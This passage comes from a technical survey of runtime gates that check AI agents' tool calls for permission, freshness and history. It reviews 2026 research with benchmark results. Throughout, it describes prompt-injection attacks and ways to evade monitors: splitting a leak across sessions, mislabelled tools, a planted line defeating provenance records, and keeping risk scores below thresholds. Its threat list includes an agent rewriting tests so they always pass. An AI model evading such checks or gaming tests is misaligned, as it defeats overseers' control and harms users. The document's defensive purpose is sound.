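Renewals may be much faster than that when the checking service is nearby. Santos-Grueiro found that CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds per check compared with a simpler authorization check, and less than a millisecond on average to a complete operation of about 50 milliseconds. As with Kodathala's gateway, this delay is negligible next to a model call. Delay matters more with distant services, human reviewers, and programs that run thousands of actions without consulting a model.

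Getting approval early also saves time. *ZeroGate* (Wang, 2026) describes a system for actions whose details are settled before they run, such as publishing a finished report at a set hour. An approval service reviews the exact request in advance and signs a pass for it. When the action is due, a local gate only has to check the pass.

Wang measured the final step in 4,800 file uploads to a cloud service. With one upload at a time, 95% of final steps took less than about 11 milliseconds with a prepared pass and 25 milliseconds without one. With 32 uploads at a time, the figures were 10 and 334 milliseconds. But the whole process took longer with prepared passes, averaging 4.3 seconds instead of 0.05 for single uploads, mostly because the passes waited their turn. Early approval makes sense if the action would have had to wait anyway, but it leaves more time for the facts it relied on to change.

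### ZeroGate and the matching stale copies

A ZeroGate pass combines several of the limits. It covers one exact action, including a fingerprint of the content, and can be used only once before it expires. It also lists the versions of the policy and other facts it was based on. Before the action goes out, the gate recomputes the fingerprint from the final request, so changing one word of the report makes the pass useless. The gate then marks the pass as used and writes a receipt in a single database transaction, so either both happen or neither does. If the database fails, the gate refuses the action.

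The gate compares the pass with its own stored copy of the current policy version and revocation epoch. That copy may also be out of date, so a match doesn't prove that the pass is current. Suppose the approval service signs a pass under policy version 12, and the gate's copy also shows version 12. The company then moves to version 13, but the update doesn't reach the gate. The pass and the copy still match, so the gate allows the action.

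Better software in the gate can't fix this, because a gate cut off from the approval service has the same information whether or not a revocation has occurred. Wang lists three options for the gate: accept that its information may be stale, refuse everything while disconnected, or rely on a separate guarantee about how long updates take. ZeroGate as built has no automatic way to keep its copy current, so Wang states ZeroGate's safety guarantee only for cases where something else keeps the copy current.

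Enforcing single use has a similar limit because it depends on one shared list of used passes. Two gates in different regions with separate lists could each accept a copy of the same pass.

Expiry times work only if the gate's clock is correct. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-0 by Default* that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI accept a time returned by a tool. If a gate took the time from the agent, a false tool result could make an expired approval look current. The gate therefore needs its own clock, which neither the agent nor its tools can set.

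The gate also has to read that clock at the right moment. ZeroGate originally read it before waiting for its turn to write to the database, so a pass that expired during the wait could still get through. This was another check-to-use gap, inside the gate itself. Wang fixed it by reading the clock after the wait, then repeated the experiments.

Even a correct gate records only that an action may go ahead. If the computer crashes after the gate marks a pass as used but before the upload begins, there will be a receipt for a file that was never uploaded. The gate will correctly reject a second attempt to use the pass, so recovery must involve finding the original request and completing it before the pass expires.

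### Work that is already under way

Revoking an agent's permission doesn't necessarily stop work the agent has already started. It may have delegated subtasks, scheduled an overnight job or sent a request that is due for a retry. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes treating a revocation as complete only when there is evidence that no agent, queue or message can still use the withdrawn authority to make a protected change.

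It is hard to do this without also stopping work that is still authorized. A delegated agent may have received the same permission from two people, only one of whom has withdrawn it. The protocol therefore tracks the original source of each permission and stops only the work that depends on the withdrawn grant. Like an epoch check, it has to operate where changes take effect, because it can't recall every message in transit.

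### A hijacked agent with current permissions

All these methods test whether a permission is still good. They don't test whether the agent is using it for the user's purpose.

Suppose a user allows an email agent to send messages for the afternoon. Ten minutes later, the agent reads an email with a planted instruction and tries to forward the inbox to a stranger. The gate checks the records at exactly the right moment, but it still lets the inbox go out because the approval is ten minutes old, the credential is valid, and the policy is the latest version.

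An approval for one exact message would have prevented this, but only because it is narrow. An old approval with the same wording would have worked as well. Khan and Syed say their system doesn't solve prompt injection by itself. It can restrict an agent once another system reports a problem, through a human alert or a trust score based on the agent's conduct. Until then, a hijacked agent with current permissions passes a freshness gate.

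## Gating actions by the agent's trajectory

Suppose a user lets an agent read the company's files and email customers. The agent opens a confidential price plan and then emails an outside address. The policy permits both actions and the permissions are current, so a permission check and a freshness gate would allow both, even though the two actions together may have leaked the plan.

A trajectory gate records that the agent has read confidential data and takes this into account when the agent tries to send the email. Withholding either permission in advance would also prevent the leak, but an agent without email access can't answer a customer who only asks about opening hours.

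### Older rules that depend on history

An analyst at a financial firm who knows one oil company's plans must not advise its competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turns this into a rule for computer systems. The system groups competing companies into classes and lets each user read the files of only one company in each class. A new user can open any company's files. After opening Oil Company A's, the user can still open Bank A's, because banks and oil companies don't compete, but can't open Oil Company B's. Since access depends on what the user has already opened, the system has to record who has opened what.

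Nine years later, Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary's *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* applied the idea to programs that a browser downloads and runs. One of its policies lets a program read local files only if it has never opened a network connection, and open a connection only if it has never read a local file. This stops any program, whatever its source, from sending out what is on the disk. Keeping a full log of every request would have been slow, but this policy requires only two yes-or-no facts about each program. The policy blocks reading after connecting because an open connection can carry data later. A sent email can't, so a rule about email can allow an agent to read files after sending one.

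Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a gate of this kind, which monitors a program's steps and stops the program before a bad one, can enforce only safety properties. These are policies that forbid some bad thing from ever happening. "No message after reading a file" is a safety property because a run that breaks it does so at a definite step. The policy "no outsider learns anything about the file" doesn't qualify, because the monitor sees only one run and can't tell from that run alone whether the policy was broken. If a program reads a secret file and then sends the word "yes", whether the message reveals anything depends on what the program would have sent if the file had been different.

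A monitor meant to stop leaks therefore has to enforce a stricter rule than its owner wants, and will block some harmless messages. Better engineering can reduce how often this happens, but Schneider's result means no monitor of this kind can enforce the rule against leaks exactly.

### Policies on paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a general form for such rules. They call the trajectory a path, and a policy is a function that the gate evaluates before each action:

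π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

| Input | Meaning | In the price plan example |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's identity and registered details | A customer service agent |
| P | The path so far | It has opened the confidential plan |
| s\* | The proposed action and its arguments | An email to an outside address |
| Σ | A record shared by all the organisation's agents | No other agent has opened the plan |

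The output is the probability that the action would violate the policy. Most policies return only 0 or 1, but some return values in between. Suppose the company rates its files for sensitivity from 0 to 4 and rates the price plan 3. After the agent reads the plan, one of Kaptein and colleagues' example policies would score any external message at 3/4 and any internal message at 0.

They present ordinary access control as the special case that doesn't use history. It uses only the agent's identity and the type of action, and returns 0 if that type is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. This is true almost by definition, since a function doesn't have to use all its inputs. But it helps sort policies, because any rule that needs P can't be written as a list of permissions. Instructions in a prompt don't fit the form, because they make some paths less likely but nothing evaluates the action.

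When several policies apply, the gate combines their scores:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)(1 − π₃)…

Three policies that each return a score of 0.2 give a combined score of 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. Depending on the combined score, the gate allows the action, pauses it for a hint or a person's approval, or ends the task. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores can combine to block an action that no single policy would block. The formula also treats the policies as independent, which they aren't if the same confidential read raises two of their scores.

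The paper reports no experiments, but it describes a product from Kyvvu, the company where Kaptein and Khan work. The product's scores are severity ratings, and nobody has yet compared them with real violation rates, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that three in four such emails are leaks.

### A machine with two states

Most of these policies don't need the whole path. A few facts are enough, such as the highest sensitivity so far or whether anyone has approved the action. For the price plan, one fact will do, and a small state machine can hold it. This one adapts an example of Schneider's, and it runs after the ordinary permission check:

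```text
CLEAN (start)
    read a confidential file   -> allow, move to EXPOSED
    anything else              -> allow, stay in CLEAN

EXPOSED
    send an external message   -> refuse, stay in EXPOSED
    anything else              -> allow, stay in EXPOSED
```

| Sequence | State before the second action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the public price list, then email a customer | CLEAN | Both allowed |
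| Email a customer, then read the confidential plan | CLEAN | Both allowed, and the machine moves to EXPOSED |
| Read the confidential plan, then email a customer | EXPOSED | The email is refused |

The second and third sequences contain the same two actions, so a check that looks at each action separately has to treat them alike.

The machine also blocks the third email if it contains only "see you on Tuesday", which is the kind of error Schneider's result predicts. A designer could add a state that permits an external message after a person has approved it. The gate would then have to check that the approval covers that message and is still current.

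### Fixed rules about sequences

*Bounded Agents* describes a gate built mainly on rules that forbid two types of action from occurring in the same session, in either order. Longer rules forbid an ordered sequence, because an agent might read a confidential file, copy it into a new document and send that document through an internal channel without ever completing a forbidden pair. Each of the four kinds of work in AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated accounts, needed three to seven pairs and two to eight longer sequences.

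The researcher inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so that the test of the gate didn't depend on whether a model fell for an attack. No attempts to steal data or money succeeded with the gate, compared with between 75% and 100% without it, depending on the type of account.

Across all attack types, 18 of 609 attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar entry. The other four deleted a file after a read, a pair of actions that was not on the list. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but 39.9% succeeded when a single pair was missing. A proof shows that the gate prevents every forbidden outcome, provided the list covers them all. Because the list names forbidden combinations rather than allowed ones, an omission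 can easily go unnoticed.

The rules also don't prevent harm that takes only one permitted action. InjecAgent's other attacks, which cause direct harm instead of stealing data, succeeded 60.4% of the time with the full list in place.

*Bounded Agents* compares its system with Progent, which checks the arguments of each call. Both systems ran the same AgentDojo tasks with the same model, and Progent used hand-written rules.

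| | Progent | *Bounded Agents* |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 0% | 0% |
| Banking tasks completed under attack | 59.7% | 58.8% |
| Office tasks completed under attack | 88.5% | 86.7% |

Progent's average advantage of 1.6 points is within the two-point margin that the researcher had decided in advance to count as equal. The comparison used an older version of Progent than the one that requires approval for expansions. No attack succeeded against either system, so the comparison can't show which is more secure. It suggests that on tasks this short, careful rules about arguments can do as well as rules about history.

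History is more useful when nobody can know the right argument in advance. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week. The payee's name isn't in the request, so a rule written beforehand has to allow payments to anyone or to no one. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, solve this by listing permitted sequences and refusing everything else. A simplified policy for the refund would be:

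```text
list_transactions                 save the result as T
then send_money                   recipient and amount must match
                                  a payment from last week in T
```

A model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent has read anything else. Progent's model can propose new rules after reading the results of a tool call. In Sapien, the rule for the refund stays fixed and only the values come from the transaction list, so hostile text might affect those values but can't change the rule.

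Tiffany and colleagues checked whether each policy would let a completely hijacked agent carry out an attack. The policies ruled out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo. On Toolathlon, which has longer tasks, they ruled out 62% to 85%, about twice as many as lists of permitted tools did. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the policies as without them. Long tasks can be completed in many legitimate ways, and a policy that allows all of them leaves an attacker more room, as the lower Toolathlon figures illustrate.

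Even a perfect checker depends on its policy. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that its gate applies rules about past actions exactly as formally defined. On a customer service benchmark with five small and medium-sized Qwen models, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, while guarded agents made none, which follows from the gate's design. More usefully, task success didn't change significantly when refusals included an explanation. For four of the five models, agents completed more tasks when refusals included an explanation than when they didn't.

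### Tracking where data came from

The two-state machine treats every external message as unsafe after a confidential read. A system can make finer decisions by labeling each piece of data with its source and checking the labels when the agent acts.

CaMeL, a system from 2025, is the best-known example for agents. *AGENTGUARDIAN* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as separating a trusted flow of steps from untrusted content and recording where data came from. If the user asks the agent to summarize an email and send the summary to Dana, the steps come from that request. Text inside the email can end up in the summary, but it can't add a step that sends the inbox to somebody else.

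*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) applies a narrower check to chosen arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill to a specific account, but a note planted in a transaction record gives the attacker's account instead. AGENTCAP records which values came from the user and which came from untrusted text. It refuses the attacker's account because it came only from untrusted text. It would accept the same account number if the user had also given it.

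With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AGENTCAP as a whole cut attack success from 45.6% to 5.1%, and utility under attack rose slightly, from 73.6% to 74.9%. With GPT-5.4, attack success fell from 33.2% to zero. Utility without an attack fell by 3.1 points with GPT-4o and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used arguments that no rule protected, or arrived through fields that nobody had labelled as untrusted.

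AGENTCAP kept attack success about as low as Progent did and completed more tasks under attack, 74.9% against 59.6%. This appears to favor using the agent's history more than the tie in *Bounded Agents* does, but much of the difference may come from who wrote the rules. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao prepared AGENTCAP's rules for each type of account before the test, while GPT-4o generated Progent's during each run.

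Attackers can also target the record of where values came from. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested several rules on recorded runs. A simple check of a value's origin relied on the text in the record being trustworthy, and a single planted line defeated it in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the lookup that produced it fixed this without causing extra false alarms.

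Labels are also hard to maintain inside a language model. Ordinary software can pass a label along with each variable, but a model combines everything it has read into new text. *Bounded Agents* gives this as the reason for tracking types of action instead, which is cruder but practical.

### Learned rules and trust scores

Writing sequence rules takes effort, so Abaev and colleagues built AgentGuardian to learn them. It records an agent's tool calls during a trial period and builds a graph of which tool may follow which. One research agent, for example, always listed the files in a folder, then read some, then searched the internet. After the trial, AgentGuardian refuses any other order. It also learns the usual form of each tool's inputs, the hours when the agent works and how long its steps take.

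The researchers tested AgentGuardian on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. It learned from 60 harmless runs of each, then caught 18 of 20 runs with misleading inputs and wrongly rejected 8 of 80 harmless ones. With only 20 misleading runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Half of the false rejections involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other half involved legitimate sequences of steps that hadn't come up in the trial period.

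Learning also depends on nobody misleading the agent during the trial period, because the system would otherwise learn the attack as normal. Somebody should also read the resulting rules. One rule that the researchers print is supposed to restrict file reading to certain text files in two folders, but its last alternative accepts any text file whose path contains no spaces.

AGENTCAP adds to its fixed rules a trust score for each agent, which ranges from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.8. Each anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7. An anomaly can be a refused request or a completed call that the surrounding software marks as abnormal.

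| Event | Calculation | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.8 | |
| First anomaly | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.560 | The agent keeps the permissions it holds |
| Second anomaly | 0.560 × 0.7 | 0.392 | It loses permission to write |
| Third anomaly | 0.392 × 0.7 | 0.274 | It loses all permissions and can't get new ones |

Each normal outcome raises the score by 1% of its distance from 1, so trust recovers slowly. In the published banking policy, an agent needs a score of at least 0.8 to get permission for a payment. After one anomaly, it would need 79 normal outcomes in a row to reach that level again, even if the anomaly was an honest mistake.

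Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings. Depending on the setting, the agent lost all its permissions after 1 to 10 anomalies, and the one legitimate request in each trial still went through. The settings therefore matter a great deal, but these results give little evidence about which are right.

A score reduces an agent's whole history to one number, which doesn't show which actions are dangerous together. If reading the price plan and emailing an outsider both counted as normal outcomes, the score would rise slightly. AGENTCAP relies on separate rules for forbidden combinations. The score is better suited to catching an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but only if the probes come fairly close together. With the default settings, an agent with 21 normal outcomes after every anomaly would lose write access, but its score would never fall below 0.3, the threshold for losing all access.

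### Why most alarms may be false

Hostile runs are probably rare in most workplaces, and this affects how useful an alarm is. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is hostile, and a gate catches 90% of hostile runs but also flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million runs:

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms are real, or about 0.9%. In general, if h is the share of hostile runs, c the share of those that the gate catches, and f the share of harmless runs that it flags:

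share of alarms that are real = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

Catching every hostile run would raise the share of alarms that are real to only about 1%. Reducing false alarms helps far more. For half of the alarms to be real, the gate could flag only about 1 in 11,000 harmless runs.

Measured false-alarm rates are much higher than 1%. AgentGuardian rejected 10% of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues tested five general rules, such as requiring an earlier approval for any payment, deletion or external message. On recorded AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. At those rates, if 1 run in 10,000 were hostile, only about one alarm in 4,200 would be real. On banking tasks, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of harmless runs, because banking agents routinely make payments. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general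 rules suitable for choosing runs for people to review, but too imprecise for blocking actions.

The share of alarms that are real matters most when people have to review them. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands and got worse as the prompts accumulated, so a reviewer whose alarms are nearly all false would probably soon stop reading them. If the gate instead refuses the action and returns the reason to the agent, a false alarm leads to a retry or, at worst, a failed task.

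The result also depends heavily on how common attacks are. If 1 run in 100 were hostile, 48% of the alarms in the first example would be real. A gate that is useless for an agent working on internal files might therefore be worthwhile for one that reads email from strangers.

### Slow drift

Some harmful trajectories contain no suspicious step and no attacker. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules traffic on a 5G mobile network. Operators divide the network into slices, each with its own share of the capacity, and one slice serves public safety. The agent repeatedly lowers that slice's priority a little to help other users. Every change passes its own check, but eventually the slice can't recover within the time the rules require.

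The individual checks fail because small permitted changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the public safety slice starts with 30% of the capacity, and the policy allows any change of up to two percentage points. Ten two-point cuts would reduce the slice to 10%, and a gate that compares each change only with the limit would allow all of them.

A gate can prevent this by keeping a running total and, for example, refusing any change that would bring the day's reductions above six points. Such a rule is a safety property in Schneider's sense, so it is easy to enforce once written. The difficulty is knowing beforehand which totals matter. In Lotfi and colleagues' second example, a hospital agent speeds up several discharges, each with a good reason, until patients as a group have had less observation than the care plan requires. Both examples are illustrations rather than experimental results.

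Scores don't solve the problem if every step stays below the threshold. Kaptein and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's scores over many runs with its earlier record. This requires a reliable baseline and a decision about how much change is too much. If the baseline updates itself from recent runs, it can drift along with the agent.

### Gaps in the record

A trajectory gate can check only what its record contains. Kekatos and colleagues' rules had a high rate of false alarms largely because they required an earlier approval, and AgentDojo's logs contain no approvals. A rule against payments without approval therefore prohibited every payment. The logs also lack timestamps, which rules out conditions such as "approved within the past 24 hours". A live gate could do better than these tests suggest if its harness records approvals and timestamps.

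Wrong labels cause similar problems. In one test in *Bounded Agents*, 60 of 200 stealthy attacks got through because two tools for exporting data were labeled as ordinary writing. With the correct labels, a rule already on the list would have blocked those attacks.

Code that the agent writes leaves a larger gap. If the agent's script reads the price plan and sends it out, the harness may record only "run script". Kaptein and colleagues recommend running such code in a sandbox that reports each system call as a separate step. *ActPlane* (2026) moves the tracking into the operating system's kernel, which passes labels along as programs run, so the label follows the data whether the agent uses a file tool, a shell command or its own script. ADEPT, the early system that Saltzer and Schroeder described, labelled files in a similar way.

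### Actions split between agents

Suppose one agent reads the price plan and saves a summary in a shared folder. A second agent, which has never opened a confidential file, emails the summary to a customer. If each agent has its own two-state machine, the second is still in the CLEAN state, so its email goes out.

Brewer and Nash described the same leak between two people. One analyst may read about Oil Company A and Bank A, and another about Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's secrets into the bank's files, the second can read them. To prevent this, Brewer and Nash barred users from writing to one company's files if they could read another company's secrets. This stops the leak, but an analyst who can read about two companies can't write to either company's files.

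An attacker can also spread a forbidden sequence over time. Edjlali and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could divide it among several programs, so the system has to keep the history after each program ends. *Bounded Agents* keeps one history for all the agents in a session but starts a new one with each session. In its tests, an attack that read data in one session and sent it in another succeeded, as expected from the design.

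Kaptein and colleagues' shared record, Σ, is meant for these cases. For work that one agent delegates to another, they propose passing back at least the highest sensitivity of anything the second agent read. How much more to pass back is an open question. In Kyvvu's product, updates to the shared record take time to reach every agent, so the gate can miss a violation when many agents act at once. Making every agent wait for the latest record would prevent these misses but slow all the agents down.

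A shared, lasting record also needs a rule for when to clear the EXPOSED state. If the state never ends and spreads to every agent that opens a shared file, soon few agents will be able to email a customer. Clearing it at the end of each session keeps the agents useful but lets through an attack that is delayed until the next session.

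## Which threats each gate stops

Permission, freshness and trajectory gates check different facts, so an attack that one gate stops can get past the other two. To compare them, suppose the agent repairing the failing test works under all three.

The permission gate consists of the sandbox's file rules, the network proxy and the rules on tool calls. It lets the agent read and edit the repository, run the tests, contact the package registry and comment on the project's public issues. The freshness gate checks that approvals, credentials and file versions are still current. The trajectory gate is the two-state machine, which blocks external messages once the agent has read confidential data. As before, the repository contains customer records, and the cloud credential file is elsewhere on the disk.

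Eight things could go wrong:

- **Theft to an unknown host:** planted text tells the agent to send the customer records to an attacker's server.
- **Theft through an approved service:** planted text tells the agent to publish the records on the registry under the attacker's account.
- **Deceived user:** the developer pastes in a stranger's prompt, and one of its steps sends the credential file to an outside address.
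- **Action after revocation:** the security team withdraws its approval of a library at noon, and the agent installs the library at one o'clock.
- **Harmful sequence:** the agent reads the records, then quotes some of them in a public comment from the developer's own account.
- **Slow drift:** over many repairs, the agent keeps raising the error that the test tolerates, until the test catches nothing.
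- **Damage within permitted files:** the agent deletes working code or rewrites the test so that it always passes.
- **Flaw in the sandbox:** code in the test run exploits a kernel bug and escapes.

In the table, "stopped" means the gate blocks the harmful action, and "limited" means some harm can still get through. "Detected" means the gate leaves evidence for someone to act on, and "missed" means its rules allow the action.

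| Threat | Permission gate | Freshness gate | Trajectory gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft to an unknown host | Stopped, if all traffic has to go through the proxy | Missed, because no approval has changed | Stopped, if the records carry a confidential label |
| Theft through an approved service | Limited, if the rules cover the account and function as well as the host | Missed, because the registry is still approved | Stopped, if publishing counts as an external message |
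| Deceived user | Stopped, if the user can't lift the file or network rule | Missed, because the request is new | Stopped, if the credential file carries a label and the user can't override the gate |
| Action after revocation | Missed, unless someone also changes the policy | Stopped, if the gate learns of the withdrawal before the action | Missed, unless the withdrawal enters the record |
| Harmful sequence | Missed, unless the policy withholds one of the steps | Missed, because both permissions are current | Stopped, if a rule covers the combination |
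| Slow drift | Limited, if a rule caps the value itself | Missed, because each approval is current | Detected, if the gate compares runs with a fixed baseline |
| Damage within permitted files | Limited to the files the agent can write | Limited, if a version check protects other people's newer edits | Detected, if the record lists each change |
| Flaw in the sandbox | Limited, if a separate boundary holds | Limited, if the escaped code still needs a permission checked elsewhere | Detected, if the monitor runs outside the sandbox |

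### Entries open to dispute

The permission gate's "missed" entry for the harmful sequence applies when the task needs both the customer records and the public comment. If the repair doesn't need the records, a policy that hides them is the better defence.

The trajectory gate stops theft through the registry, but once the agent has opened the records, the gate may also block a harmless request for a library's version number. The agent can avoid this by fetching everything it needs from the registry before opening the records.

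Claude nearly always leaked the credential file in Anthropic's exercise, but no rule there blocked the file or the destination, so the result doesn't contradict the table's "stopped" rating for the deceived user. The condition in the table matters because someone who has persuaded a developer to paste in a prompt may also persuade them to click "allow", so an administrator should control the rule.

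In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), a revocation always blocks a call that the system hasn't yet admitted, but blocks an admitted call only if the system checks again immediately before the action.

LangChain, a common framework for building agents, can pause for a person's approval before a tool call. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts behind the approval during this pause, and all 28 writes awaiting approval then went ahead without authority. In matched runs, a check in front of the tool blocked all 28. A more careful model wouldn't have helped, because the model had no turn between the change and the write.

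Some changes are hard for any freshness gate to detect. Anthropic warns that a tool hosted by someone else can change its behaviour after a user has approved it. The gate can catch this only if the tool has a version number or fingerprint to compare. Revocation through chains of delegated permissions also remains largely unsolved, according to *Always-On Agents*.

A permission rule that caps the final value can limit slow drift without tracking history. For example, the rule "the tolerated error may never exceed 1%" works however many small steps the agent takes. For a coding agent, though, that tolerance is probably a number inside a text file, where a rule on tool calls won't detect it. A trajectory gate could stop the drift as well as detect it if it kept a running total of the right quantity. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent with long-term memory and access to its own risk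 scores might learn to keep each step below the threshold, which is a good reason not to show agents their scores.

For a flaw in the sandbox, the freshness entry refers to systems such as OpenAI's Control Room, which can cut an escaped agent off from its model. Doing so wouldn't stop an ordinary program the agent had already started outside the sandbox.

### The combined test

An action should proceed only if the policy permits it, its basis is current and the agent's history makes it acceptable:

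allow(a) = permitted(a, policy) ∧ current(basis of a, now) ∧ acceptable(a, history)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a refusal by any gate blocks the action. A missing permission blocks it even after a new approval, as does a withdrawn approval even when the history is clean. Mistaken refusals block actions too, so if the three gates wrongly refuse 1%, 2% and 3% of harmless actions, the combined test refuses between 3% and 6% of them, depending on how much the gates' mistakes overlap.

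*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents the closest formal version. Such agents can often make the same change in several ways, such as clicking through a dialog box or typing a command, so an agent can bypass a check on the dialog box if the command is unchecked. Zhu and Wang's system therefore translates each request into a standard description of its effect, including who is acting, on what and for which recipient.

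The system checks an action twice. In the "prepare" stage, it tests the action against the policy and the history, records the current state of the target, and issues a ticket. In the "commit" stage, just before the action runs, it translates the request again and refuses if the effect, route, approval, target or history no longer matches the ticket. It also repeats the policy and history tests.

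If the agent reads a confidential document, the system labels the result. If the agent later uses that result in a message to an outsider, the system treats the message as disclosure, which the current approval must explicitly allow. A new approval doesn't erase the history, so the agent can't avoid this rule by asking for permission again.

Zhu and Wang ran 3,464 scripted cases. The system allowed 960 actions immediately and 192 after issuing a new ticket, and refused the other 2,312. An independent checker accepted every recorded run. These results are good evidence that the software follows its own rules for the 60 routes its designers listed. The test doesn't measure how well a real agent would work under those rules, and Zhu and Wang exclude availability from their security goals.

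### Why the order matters

If nothing changed while the gates were running, their order would affect only the cost. In practice, approvals, files and histories do change, so a sensible procedure is:

```text
1. refuse if the policy does not permit the action
2. refuse, or ask a person, if the history makes it unacceptable
3. in one indivisible step:
       check that every approval and version is current
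       repeat steps 1 and 2 if the policy or history has changed
       carry out the action and add it to the history
4. apply any new restrictions, then give the agent the result
```

The permission check comes first because it usually takes the least work. Kaptein and colleagues recommend testing rules that need only the agent's identity and the type of action before consulting any history. Some rules, such as permitted working hours, need checking only when the task starts. Refusing early also means that nobody has to review an action the policy would have blocked anyway.

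The freshness check has to come last because any earlier result can expire. If a trajectory gate pauses an action for 20 minutes while someone reviews it, a freshness check from before the pause may be out of date. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) lists what to recheck immediately before an important action: the exact thing being changed, the policy, any revocation, the scope, and whether someone has already used a single-use approval.

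The history can also go out of date. Suppose the agent queues an email with a summary file attached, and the trajectory gate approves it because the agent has read nothing confidential. While the email waits, the agent reads the customer records and copies them into the summary. If the gate doesn't check again before the email is sent, the records go out under the earlier approval.

Step 4 prevents a similar gap after a read. If the agent received confidential data before the gate recorded the read, it could send the data during the delay.

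### When a gate is unavailable

A gate that can't complete its check usually refuses the action, as Control Room and the freshness gates do. The permission gate in *Before the Tool Call* (2026) also refuses if it can't load the policy. Kaptein and colleagues consider refusal the only acceptable default where regulation requires the controls. They also recommend backup systems, health monitoring and time limits that end in a refusal, because the gate is a single point of failure.

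The harness often doesn't need to refuse every action when part of the system fails. If the approval service fails, the agent can still read the source code and run tests, but it shouldn't install a library whose approval it can't confirm. If the history is unavailable, the harness can assume that the agent has read confidential data and block external messages. Only the loss of the permission gate has to stop everything, because that gate authorizes every action.

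Khan and Syed propose another middle course, in which the system can move a risky request into a "jail", an isolated environment with fewer permissions. They intend it for agents whose security is in doubt, but it could also let harmless work continue during some outages.

A failure during the action is harder to handle. If the connection breaks after the harness sends a payment request, the payment may or may not have gone through. Zhu and Wang's system records such a result as "indeterminate" and doesn't treat the missing receipt as proof that nothing happened. It also gives each operation an identifier that works only once, so a retry can't make the same payment twice.

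### How one fault can open every gate

People often assume that three gates are much safer than one. Suppose each gate independently misses one attack in ten. All three would then miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But if they all run in one proxy, and an attacker can bypass that proxy in 1% of cases, the combined rate is:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 1.1%

That is 11 times worse, and even this calculation is optimistic. For several threats in the table, only one of the three gates has any relevant information, so that gate provides all the protection.

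The gates can also share records, so one compromised or incorrect record can affect more than one gate. A wrong label on a tool, like those that let attacks through in *Bounded Agents*, can cause both a permission rule and the trajectory gate to give the wrong result. An attacker with a stolen administrator password could change the policy, restore a revoked approval and erase the history.

Having several approvers doesn't necessarily help. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) notes that approvers aren't independent if they share administrators, software updates or keys. A company can reduce this risk by putting the network boundary on a separate system and having different people administer the approval service, but it will still have to trust some component. Khan and Syed, for example, assume that nobody has taken over the parts that make and enforce decisions.

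### What the gates cost

| Cost | Permission gate | Freshness gate | Trajectory gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing policies | Rules for each kind of task | A list of the facts each approval depends on | Labels for data and rules about sequences |
| Delay | Usually negligible | Small, unless the service is distant or a person has to approve again | Small for a few stored facts, longer for a record that many agents share |
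| False refusals | The policy omits something the task needs | A harmless change invalidates an approval | A harmless combination resembles a leak |
| Stored history | Little or none | Versions, revocations and used passes | Past actions, perhaps across sessions |
| User attention | Requests for more access | Repeated approvals | Alarms and requests for exceptions |

Writing policies takes work for all three, and shortcuts have their own problems. Yan describes Janus, a system whose assistant turns a user's single decision into a broader rule. In simulated tests, a rule that suited one case could be wrong for a later one. When a model does the checking, a short statement of scope can help. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) added one to each request, naming details such as the permitted owner and component. These statements came from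 the correct answers, so someone still has to know the right scope.

Freshness checks can block much legitimate work when several agents change the same thing. Santos-Grueiro had 16 workers try to update one support ticket at the same time. The first update created a new version, which invalidated the other 15 approvals, so only 6.25% of the attempts succeeded. With separate tickets and enough time before the approvals expired, nearly all attempts succeeded.

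The refusals were correct under the rule, but the rule may have been too broad. In another test, changing a part of the ticket that the agent had never read also caused refusals. Tying approvals only to the relevant facts allowed all nine harmless actions that a single service-wide version counter had blocked. Zhang and colleagues also explicitly require their system to block outdated permissions and still accept current ones. Without the second requirement, a gate that refused everything would count as perfectly safe.

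Approving exact actions in advance takes people's time. In Wang's ZeroGate, every change to an action requires a new review and signature. Heavy use of its database can also delay an action or cause the gate to refuse it.

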